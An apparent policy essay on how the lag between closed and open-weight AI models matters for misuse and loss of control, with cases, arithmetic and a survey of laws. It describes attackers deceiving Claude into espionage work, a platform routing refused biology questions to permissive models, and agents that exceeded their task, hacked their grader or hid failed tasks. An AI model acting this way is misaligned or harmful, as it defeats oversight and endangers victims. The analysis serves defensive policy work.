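Toner values these trials because an earlier forecast lengthens the adaptation buffer, but small trials give imprecise forecasts. Suppose six of 20 novices succeed with the model and two of 20 without it. The uplift is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 12, so chance could explain the difference. A larger trial would estimate the uplift more precisely but take up more of the lag.

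Tests also can't show whether anybody would use a dangerous ability, a point Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) makes about biology. Tests of the company's 2025 models clearly showed that they couldn't meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. The evidence for current models is no longer clear, so Anthropic put stronger biology safeguards on Fable 5 as a precaution. A developer has to watch how people use its models to learn what they attempt.

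### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that a group was using Claude to break into organisations' networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

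The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, and copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and building an exploit, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the attack.

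Monitoring revealed details that a capability test would probably have missed. The group mostly used ordinary open-source hacking tools, so the new part was the software that connected them. Claude's errors also hindered the operators, who had to check its results because it sometimes claimed to have stolen passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic mapped the operation over ten days and banned accounts as it found them. It also notified victims and authorities.

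In its November 2025 account, Anthropic predicted that these techniques would spread. By September 2026, it had found them in use among every class of attacker it investigated, and anyone could download tools for much of the supporting software. Saxe regards GLM-5.2, from June 2026, as the first open-weight model widely seen as capable of such long tasks. If he is right, Anthropic's account gave the public about seven months' notice.

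### From a warning to a repair

A warning protects people only if someone acts on it. The most complete example is in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). The group found that criminals were planning a mass attack using a previously unknown flaw in a popular open-source administration tool. The flaw let an attacker who already had a password skip the second login check. The attack script contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, which gave the researchers high confidence that an AI model had helped write it.

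Google told the tool's maker, and a patch followed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). Google thinks its discovery may have prevented the attack, though the criminals' mistakes probably helped too.

But Google doesn't believe the criminals used its Gemini model. The researchers learned of the flaw by analysing the exploit, and could have done the same if the attackers had run an open-weight model in private. The case is good evidence for threat research in general, but it does little to show that closed deployment is valuable.

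A second complete chain began with Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview and ended with Mozilla's repairs to Firefox. It did depend on a closed model, but not on catching anyone misusing that model.

The published results of monitoring are mostly changes to the developer's own safeguards. After the espionage campaign, Anthropic improved its classifiers and began building systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It has also worked with victims of the extortion group ShinyHunters, but hasn't described what those victims changed. Victims rarely publicize such fixes, so some may have made them without any public record.

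A biological case from May 2026 shows how a response can fail to last. One of Claude's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer Claude. It banned the accounts, helped take down the networks that disguised the users' location, and alerted governments and other AI companies.

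The operator regained access within days. It then changed the platform so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm. Anthropic had discovered work that outsiders might never have heard about, but the operator also learned which requests to keep away from Claude.

### Attackers who run their own models

Saxe argues that logging deterred attackers even when safeguards didn't stop them. An attacker might open a fake account and trick a closed model into helping, but if the developer noticed later, the logs would expose the attacker's methods, goals and targets. GLM-5.2 removed that risk of exposure for anyone able to run it on eight high-end Nvidia chips. A Lawfare contributor describes an attacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with vague, low-skill prompts, and thinks the same person could now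 automate just as much with the open-weight Qwen 3.6 on a private machine.

Some attackers had not left the monitored services by the summer. In February 2026 Google reported that Xanthorox, a criminal service advertised as an independent model, relied on commercial models whose safeguards it had bypassed. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model. All failed, but the effort suggests that some attackers will risk exposure to get a better model.

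That incentive weakens as the lag shrinks. Anthropic's cases end in August 2026, the month Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, so they can't show whether attackers switched to open-weight models afterwards. Some attackers also use both kinds of model, such as a China-based researcher who built software for targeting air defences and ran a private model alongside Claude.

| Where the attacker runs the model | Who can see the requests |
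|---|---|
| Closed model, own account | The developer |
| Closed model, stolen access key | The developer, under an innocent customer's name |
| Open-weight model, rented service | The hosting company, if it keeps logs |
| Open-weight model, own machines | Only the attacker |

Even on closed services, each developer may see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably from Russia, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other models.

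### What a count of bans can measure

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account's risk based on the attacker, the model's contribution and the possible harm. The share of accounts scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the next six.

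Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The odds that a banned account was in the riskier group went from about 0.50 (0.335/0.665) to about 1.28 (0.561/0.439). For detection to explain the whole rise, with no change in the real mix of attackers, Anthropic would need to have become roughly 2.5 times better at catching riskier accounts relative to low-risk ones. That would be a big improvement in six months, so some of the rise is probably real. But the sample includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, so it doesn't represent all bans, let alone all attackers.

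The total number of reports is an even poorer guide, because

reported misuse = actual misuse × share on monitored services × share detected

Suppose misuse doubles from 100 cases to 200 while the share on monitored services falls from 80% to 30%, and developers detect half of the cases on those services. Reports would fall from 40 to 30, and a government that relied on them would think the problem was easing.

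Monitoring is probably more useful for learning how attackers work. In the same sample, 69% of accounts used Claude to develop tools such as malware, but only 6.5% used it to move through a network after breaking in. Those few accounts had higher risk scores on average. The Chinese espionage group used 30 techniques, no more than dozens of medium-risk accounts did, but it received the maximum risk score of 100. A defender who judged attackers by the number of techniques they used would have underestimated the group.

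Observed misuse also lags behind the most capable models. Anthropic found no misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models between December 2025 and August 2026, apart from one case of distillation. Strong safeguards may explain this, or the most careful users may have gone undetected. Either way, the hacking cases involved weaker models, whose abilities open-weight developers were closer to matching. Tests are likely to give earlier warning of a new capability than observed misuse does.

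### Selective disclosure and lost privacy

Developers choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says it picks the most notable and novel ones. It understandably withheld the countries, institutions and biological details in its biology cases, but this leaves outsiders with little to check. Accounts of foiled attacks also advertise the safeguards that a closed developer sells. The National (2026) quoted a social media user who complained that the media repeat claims by Anthropic that nobody can verify.

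Some claims do have outside support. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, in some cases by redirecting hotel guests' internet traffic. Microsoft had reported on that method in July, two months earlier.

Monitoring also means that a company stores and reads what people write. Some customers pay for zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't keep their conversations. The virology platform used such a service to hide its content, and Anthropic concludes that advanced biology models need at least some data retention to be safe. Retention would expose many innocent users to scrutiny. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

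Anthropic can even end up examining requests from people who did not choose to use Claude. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. Anthropic's investigators saw company secrets and working passwords from people who thought they were using a Chinese model. AISI acknowledges that the privacy of open-weight models benefits users with legitimate secrets.

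### What remains visible after a release

Researchers don't need a developer's permission to test an open-weight model. They can remove its safeguards, try new tools and repeat the tests for as long as they like, which gives them a better idea of what a determined attacker could do. AISI says some of its safety research requires access to the weights. Tests of released weights usually come too late to prepare for that release, but defenders can still learn from them which attacks to expect first.

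Hosting companies can also observe attackers who rent open-weight models. In June 2025, Google found Russian government-backed hackers using malware that requested commands through Hugging Face's API. A hosting company could log and block such requests, but attackers can choose among hosts, and Saxe expects criminals to set up their own hosting.

Investigators can also learn from victims' systems. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google and its security firm Mandiant found an attack framework that exploited already patched flaws without human input.

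Closed developers can sometimes see their followers catching up, which may give them another advantage. Before GLM-5.3's release, Anthropic found that Z.ai's researchers were turning public records of software flaws into hacking exercises and using another US company's model to solve them. They used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. By Anthropic's account, Z.ai was deliberately training for hacking, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that GLM-5.3 had become better at finding flaws than planned. The activity strongly suggested what the next open-weight model would be able to do. Anthropic published the finding on 10 September, 13 days after the weights came out. It may have told governments sooner, but a hospital relying on the publication would have learned of it too late to prepare before the release.

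### Getting a warning to someone who can act

Public reports are often too slow when open-weight models trail closed ones by only four to seven months. A case that Anthropic stopped in December 2025 could have gone unpublished for nine months. Private alerts can be much faster, and a legal duty to report would leave less to the developer's discretion.

Developers can also share indicators, the technical traces that let other organisations recognise an attack, such as internet addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files. These help most when attackers reuse their tools. The Russian espionage group had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until it went undetected, so a file's fingerprint could quickly become useless. Descriptions of how attackers behave should stay useful for longer. But Guru and colleagues point out that MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue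 of attack techniques, has no entries for an AI that directs a whole attack by itself. Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how to add them.

The recipient of a warning also needs to be able to act on it. Google's warning worked because one software maker could fix the flaw. A small hospital can't do much if it hears only that attackers are using AI agents, but it can act on a notice to disconnect a particular device. In the virology case, the other AI companies whose models the platform could switch to were among those who could have used a warning. If they had all banned the operator, it would have had fewer models to use, but no company could have stopped the operator from running an open-weight model on its own servers.

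## Why the delay is worth different amounts against misuse and loss of control

A criminal who can't train an AI model has to wait for somebody else to make one available, so the open-weight lag can postpone misuse by its full length. An AI system can act against its operators even if nobody publishes its weights. That danger can begin when a developer first runs the system on its own computers, and the first system capable of acting this way will probably belong to a closed developer.

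Let c be a level of ability that is dangerous in a criminal's hands, and x a level at which a system could escape its operators' control. Leaving aside theft and bypassed safeguards, the earliest dates for each harm are

misuse: t_open(c) = t_closed(c) + L(c)

loss of control: t_closed(x)

The lag, L, appears only in the first line, so a longer lag moves the first date but not the second. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes a similar division. It discusses open weights mainly as a misuse problem, and pairs loss of control with companies' use of AI to automate their own development and oversight.

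People also know less about how to use the delay to prepare for loss of control than for misuse. To prepare for misuse, a water company can get a list of flaws to fix. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) finds that misuse has already done tangible harm, while the conditions that could trigger a catastrophic loss of control remain poorly understood.

### Why Toner excludes takeover

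Toner says her argument for adaptation buffers doesn't cover AI takeover. People have usually adapted over time to technologies that put powerful tools into the wrong hands. But they have no experience of machines smarter than themselves, so she is "much less sanguine" that adaptation would work.

The exclusion also changes which policies make sense. Toner thinks chip export controls are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, but a much more realistic way to limit who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands. She suspects some advocates of nonproliferation worry about takeover at least as much as misuse, but talk about terrorists because that sounds more respectable. Their listeners then hear a case for permanent, invasive controls that the advocates may not want.

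Scott Alexander's August 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *Open Questions On Open Weights*, gives another reason to separate the two risks. He expects small disasters to warn people about misuse, because AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective. He thinks governments would act after the first few deaths. He concedes that such attacks are rare, and that AI might improve so fast that none happens between those two stages. But a system planning a takeover would try to give no warning until it was ready, so waiting for the first small disaster could be fatal.

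Weaker systems may still reveal the problem before a stronger one can hide it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were not subtle. Amodei describes them as a swarm that attacked targets unrelated to its task, sacrificed individual agents for the group and tried to hack the system grading its work. In September he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. The July attack was a warning, but how much time it leaves depends on how fast the frontier advances, not on how long open models take to catch up.

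### Where the lag still helps

Loss of control can start with models behind the frontier. Hendrycks and colleagues describe three routes: automated AI research advances faster than its safeguards, companies and militaries become too dependent on AI to switch it off, or one person deliberately releases a capable agent without safeguards. The lag delays the third route for anyone who has to wait for open weights, but it does little about the other two.

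Open models could eventually run automated research too. But in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that current ones aren't capable enough to improve themselves and that their users lack the computing power to improve them. The writer discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models. Alexander, who says he is neutral about open weights, also thinks people outside the leading companies can use these models but not improve on them.

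The first benefit of the lag is time to study a new class of system before careless people run it. After a release, nobody can withdraw or repair every copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

Even a small chance of carelessness adds up. If each of N operators independently has a chance q of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does is

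1 − (1 − q)^N

With q at 0.1%, the probability is about 2% for 20 operators and 63% for 1,000. N may start small because the largest open models need so much hardware and expertise. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* makes this point about malicious users. N grows as running costs fall. The operators also aren't independent, since they all run the same weights and would share any flaw in them.

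Findings from the closed model may apply only partly to the open one, because another company trained the open model on different data. Two models with the same hacking score can differ in how often they deceive their users. The lag gives researchers time to develop tests for such behaviour, but someone still has to run them on the open model.

Safer methods can also spread during the lag. Amodei expects other companies to adopt technical safety methods once Anthropic publishes them. For open-weight developers, a better training method is more useful than a better monitoring system, because the results of training stay in the weights. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that nearly all the defences in an earlier Amodei essay assume that bad actors don't have the weights. Someone who has the weights and wants to unleash an agent can train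 the safety out again, so safer training is most useful against accidents. It may protect an operator who runs the model as published.

### Guards that might need guarding

The most ambitious use of the lag is to have stronger AI contain weaker AI. Alexander estimates that closed frontier models are about six months ahead of open ones. He argues that if the closed systems are aligned, they will have that time to warn people about a dangerous open model and help plan a response, and that defenders will still have the advantage afterwards. Amodei likewise expects well-directed AI to be among the best tools against carelessly built AI.

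All of this depends on the frontier system being aligned, and Alexander himself writes that nobody currently knows how to align AI. A misaligned system put in charge of defence could hide what it finds or leave itself a way to escape. It would also have six months before any open model could match it.

Let m be the chance that the frontier system itself causes a catastrophe. If it doesn't, let u be the chance that a later open model would cause one without any containment, and k the share of those cases that the frontier system prevents. The total risk is

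m + (1 − m) × u × (1 − k)

The lag can raise k because it gives defenders more time to prepare, but it doesn't affect m. The table uses invented numbers, with u set to 20%.

| Chance that the frontier system causes a catastrophe (m) | Total risk without containment | Total risk if containment prevents 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 8.8% |
| 30% | 44% | 32.8% |

Containment removes almost two thirds of the risk in the first row and about a quarter in the second. Even that estimate is generous, because it treats any frontier system that doesn't cause a catastrophe itself as a reliable guard.

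Getting m close to zero may take far longer than six months. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI companies to pause research while governments negotiate a slowdown. Lifland's view is largely compatible with Alexander's, because Alexander's six months begin after closed developers have aligned their systems, and most of Lifland's years would go into reaching that point.

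### Six months under both risks

Suppose a closed developer finishes a model that can break into the control systems of water plants and can also work unsupervised for weeks. An open-weight model with the same abilities comes out six months later, and everybody uses the time in between fairly well.

| Month | Gained against misuse | Gained against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer warns equipment makers | Researchers begin to study the model |
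| 2 | Equipment makers find the flaws | Researchers learn that the model sometimes hides failed tasks |
| 3 | They write fixes | The developer finds a training method that makes this rarer |
| 4 | A third of plants install the fixes | The developer publishes the method |
| 5 | Two thirds of plants have them | The open-weight developer adds the method to its unfinished model |
| 6 | Plants that can't install them disconnect the equipment | Hosting companies learn to spot runaway agents |

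Criminals also lack the model during every month in the misuse column. If they would otherwise have attacked two plants a month, the lag prevents 12 attacks, not counting any that the repairs prevent. If the open model arrived two months early, a third of the plants would already have their repairs.

The gains against loss of control come later and are easier to lose. An open model that arrived after month 4 would lack the safer training, so publishing the method would have done almost nothing for it. The closed model also runs inside the company the whole time, and if it escapes control in month 2, the later events in that column will never happen.

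Suppose the closed model carries a 1% chance of an irreversible loss of control each month, and all copies of the open model together carry another 1%. If both came out at the start, the risk over six months would be 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. With a six-month lag, only the closed model runs, and the risk is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%. Over those six months, the lag prevents all attacks by people who need open weights but removes only about half the risk of losing control. If the closed model carried most of that risk, the lag would remove less than half.

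### When AI does the research

Automated AI research changes how much can happen in those six months. METR, a research group that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that the company now improves its models about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

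Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why researchers themselves must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from more computing power for training as well as from better methods, so methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up by a factor of four to nine (2² to 3²). Good ideas also get harder to find, which brings Cotra's rough estimate for today to about ten. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

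Safety researchers can use the same AI, but some of their work won't go any faster. Let f be the share of the work that AI speeds up by a factor of a. A job that once took W months now takes

W × (1 − f + f/a)

months. If the frontier advances s times as fast as before, safety work keeps pace only when

s × (1 − f + f/a) ≤ 1

If AI makes the tasks it speeds up ten times faster (a = 10), it has to speed up at least 56% of the work to double the overall pace (s = 2). Hendrycks and colleagues consider a tenfold acceleration, which would fit a decade of AI development into a year. To reach that overall pace (s = 10), AI would have to speed up all of the work (f = 100%), leaving no slower work for people, such as checking whether the AI's research can be trusted. Lifland's estimate of many years already accounts for companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI.

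Misuse is a more forgiving problem than loss of control because the flaws defenders need to fix don't get harder to fix as frontier models improve. A flaw in a water plant's controller is one example, although the next dangerous ability may arrive sooner. So any speed-up in writing fixes helps, even if a technician still has to drive to the plant to install them.

If AI progress doubles in speed, six months bring what used to be a year's worth, but a legislature still has only six months to meet. For loss of control, faster research therefore probably makes each month less useful to anyone who has to make decisions at human speed. The same months might become far more valuable if researchers could trust AI to do most of the safety work, but deciding whether to trust it raises the alignment problem again.

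### What a closed lead hides

Outsiders have little chance to check how this is going. Anthropic gave METR unusual access but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Information that would help the public judge the danger could also help competitors catch up.

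Even a frank assessment can take months to reach the public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after that date.

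Public models can also give a misleading picture of the pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone who looked only at released models could treat Mythos as a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. Anthropic's unreleased models make that reading untenable, he argues. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

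Open weights let more people look for problems. Lambert cites scientific understanding as one of his reasons for building open models, and thinks AI safety needs more openness. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) opposes open release of the most capable systems but lists reproducible research and independent auditing among the benefits of open weights. An outside team can check whether a tendency one company reports also appears in another company's model, and whether a proposed fix still works after further training.

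How much this helps depends on whether dangerous tendencies develop gradually. If they do, outsiders can study them well in a model six months behind the frontier. If they appear suddenly in more capable systems, outsiders won't find them in the older model. Either way, a longer lag makes the models outsiders can study more out of date. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei accepts that open models can expand access, competition and customers' control, but rejects the claim that they necessarily make AI safer.

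A long lead for closed models also concentrates power, even if every closed model is perfectly aligned with its developer. Elizabeth Seger, now at the Tony Blair Institute, calls preventing this concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an October article in MIT Technology Review. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns that keeping the best models behind paywalls could create "a new form of digital feudalism".

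Automated research makes this worry more serious, because a company can use its lead to extend that lead. In a June post that Willison (2026) quotes, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard objects that Anthropic uses its top model for its own frontier research while trying to stop others from doing the same. He argues that a company that has the best model and says AI should slow down ought to make sure it can't use that model itself. Anthropic promised in November to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for such research, which meets a small part of Howard's demand.

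Howard wants to open up self-improving AI to as many people as possible, not slow it down. That would reduce the concentration of power but let many more operators do the most dangerous kind of research. danielms would instead have governments stop frontier development and leave current open models alone. That would limit the leading companies' power without giving anyone a more dangerous system. But open models would then catch up within months, and the halt would have to cover their developers too.

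## Do rules for closed developers matter if open models follow within months?

Rules milder than a halt face a similar problem. If a law makes closed developers refuse dangerous requests, a criminal can wait a few months and download a model that doesn't refuse them. Economists use "leakage" for activity that escapes a rule by moving elsewhere, as when a carbon tax drives factories abroad. The leakage objection to AI safety law is that rules for closed developers stop preventing misuse once an open-weight model catches up.

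### The arithmetic of leakage

Suppose misuse of a capability would do an amount of harm h each month. A rule prevents a share e of that harm while only closed models have the capability, and nothing afterwards. Over a horizon of H months, with a lag of L months, it prevents

(e × h × L) / (h × H) = e × L/H

of the total. Even if the rule works perfectly (e = 1), a five-month lag and a three-year horizon give 5/36, or about 14%. Over ten years the share falls to 4%. Real safeguards do worse. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's refusals across many subjects, in two closed models. If e is 0.7, the 14% becomes 10%.

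A rule can be worth having when it prevents only a small percentage of the harm from misuse. If misuse would cost $200 million a month, a rule that prevents it for five months saves $1 billion. The rule is worth having if it costs less than that, even if it achieves nothing afterwards.

The formula also assumes that every month is equally harmful. Harm may instead be greatest at the start, before defences exist. If it halves every six months from the day the closed model appears, the share prevented is

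(1 − 2^(−L/6)) / (1 − 2^(−H/6))

or 45% with the same lag and horizon. But that assumes defenders work during the lag. If they start only when attacks do, the rule postpones the worst months without removing them, and it prevents about 1% of the harm within the three years. Criminals may also take time to learn a new tool. If harm grows steadily from zero, the first five months contain only (5/36)², or 2%, of the total.

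Rules for closed developers prevent a somewhat larger share of the harm when new generations of models keep adding dangerous capabilities. Suppose closed developers reach a new one every six months, each equally harmful, and open models always follow five months later. Over three years without the rule, the six capabilities would do harm for 36, 30, 24, 18, 12 and 6 months, or 126 months in all. The rule removes five months from each, or 24% of the total. If each capability is twice as harmful as the one before, the rule removes 44% of the harm, because the worst capability is available only in closed models for five of its six months. Older capabilities still accumulate in open models, so the rule is most useful to people who are mainly concerned about the newest ones.

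### How a rule can backfire

A rule shortens the lag if it slows closed developers' training but not open developers'. The cost of compliance is probably a smaller problem. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that has not become law, reserves its most demanding duty for "very large" developers, who would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their safety measures continuously. To count as very large, a company must have had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years. If compliance cost $50 million, an illustrative figure, that would be at most 0.5% of that AI spending.

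Users are more likely to leave because of restrictions they notice. Refusals and sudden withdrawals change what a customer can do with a model, while a published safety report does not. Hugging Face found that closed models wouldn't analyse its attack logs. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* recounts how a June order to cut off foreign users led Anthropic to suspend its best models for everyone.

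Suppose a closed developer catches 40 of every 100 people who misuse its service. A stricter rule raises the detection rate to 60% but drives 40 of the 100 to open models. The developer now catches 60% of the remaining 60, or 36 people, down from 40. This can happen only for tasks that an open model already does well enough, so strict rules are least likely to backfire for abilities that open models lack.

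Congress is also encouraging some of this movement. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

### Which developers the laws reach

The objection is strongest against rules that apply only to closed developers. The White House's voluntary review of new frontier models seems to be one such rule. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) says that open-weight models from US companies are reportedly exempt. But the administration hasn't published the framework, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists which models the review covers as a question still unanswered.

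State laws are broader. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. They must publish a report when they deploy a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deployment, so the law covers open-weight releases, though it doesn't forbid them. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

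Neither law exempts foreign companies, but a state would struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese developer with no American assets. Young companies may also fall below the revenue threshold, although Alibaba and Meta are far above it. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), state legislators chose to move from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047, an earlier California bill. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

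The EU AI Act excuses developers of open models from some documentation duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure, whether or not the weights are public. These duties also apply to foreign companies that offer such models in the EU, and those companies must appoint a representative there. European authorities can order a model off the market, but that doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded.

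For open-weight developers, the EU's voluntary code of practice emphasises steps before release, because open models are hard to monitor afterwards (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). The code encourages pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

The tenfold difference between the European and American thresholds matters a great deal for open models. Training a language model takes roughly

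6 × N × D

operations, where N is the number of parameters it uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. An efficient model with N at 60 billion and D at 40 trillion needs about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU's threshold but only a seventh of California's. As training gets more efficient, a latecomer can match a regulated model's dangerous abilities with less computation and escape the American rules altogether, even if it is based in San Francisco.

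The FRONTIER Act would have the same weakness. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) also puts the Act's threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the bill's July text lets officials raise that number but not lower it. Raising the threshold over time makes sense if the goal is to cover only frontier models, but continuing to cover models with a fixed level of capability would require lowering it.

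The July text applies to open-weight models above the threshold. It covers any developer operating in US interstate or foreign commerce, which seems to include a Chinese company that offers its model to Americans. Releasing weights can also count as a "substantial modification" that requires a new report, so a company that sold access to a model and published the weights two weeks later might have to report twice.

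One definition in the bill could write the leakage objection into law. For weapons, the bill counts a model as a catastrophic risk if it might provide "assistance that is not publicly available". A closed developer could argue that help from its model no longer qualifies once an open-weight model gives the same help. Another clause supports the opposite reading, because it excludes information that people can already find only if they can find it outside a foundation model, the bill's term for a broadly trained general-purpose model. Unless Congress settles which reading applies, each open release could give closed developers a reason to relax their precautions. Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service, so the final wording may differ.

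Two stronger proposals followed, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before even internal use. It would also let the government block releases, limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. In Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the sponsors promise civil penalties and emergency powers against dangerous models. Neither the comparison nor the announcement mentions open weights or foreign developers.

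| Law or proposal | Status | Open-weight releases | Foreign developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Covered above 10²⁶ operations | Not exempt |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Due in January 2027 | Covered above 10²⁶ operations | Covered if the model operates in the state |
| EU AI Act | In force | Full safety duties for systemic risk | Covered if they offer the model in the EU |
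| White House review | Voluntary, unpublished | US-made models reportedly exempt | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Proposed, since revised | Covered above 10²⁶ operations | Covered if active in US commerce |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Unclear from public summaries | Unclear from public summaries |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Unclear from public summaries | Unclear from public summaries |

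Some of the most capable open models come from China, whose own rules don't fully address catastrophic risks. According to Özcan and colleagues, China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to open and closed models alike. But Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web, says Chinese rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic hacking or biological misuse. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for governing open-source AI, and the same was true of incident reporting.

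### Which duties survive a shorter lag

Laws can require several quite different things of a developer, and a shorter lag weakens some of them much more than others.

| Duty | Twelve-month lag | Four-month lag | No lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, monitoring and identity checks | Hold back new kinds of misuse for up to a year | Hold them back for a season | Stop only people who can't or won't use an open model |
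| Testing before release | Gives most defenders time to act | Helps if they get the results within weeks | Gives no advance warning of misuse |
| Security of weights | Protects a long head start | Protects a short one | Does little against misuse |
| Incident reports | Useful | Useful if fast | Useful for learning about attacks and loss of control |
| Oversight of internal use | Useful | Useful | Useful |

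With a twelve-month lag, nearly all of these duties are worthwhile, even a slow one such as approval before release. If officials take two months to examine a model and give selected defenders access during that time, those defenders still have ten months to work after approval. Securing the weights is especially valuable because a thief can end the lag early. The state laws are weak on this point, and a theft of weights that hasn't hurt anyone yet might go unreported. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that their definition of a critical safety incident requires actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss. The FRONTIER Act's July text counts any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and gives the developer 72 hours to report it.

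With a four-month lag, speed matters more than thoroughness. The July text requires the outside assessors of very large developers to report at least every six months. If an ability appears at a random point in that cycle, the next report comes three months later on average. That leaves nine months of a twelve-month lag but only one month of a four-month lag. The bill also requires a report when a new model comes out, which is much more useful when the lag is short. Developers may black out parts of this report for security reasons, as long as the government gets the full version.

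The SAFE AI Act has a bigger timing problem because, as Hashim and colleagues point out, most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, though the emergency powers would apply almost at once. With a five-month lag, open models would by then have matched everything that closed developers released in the first 13 months of that period. The Act's access rules could then restrict access only to newer abilities.

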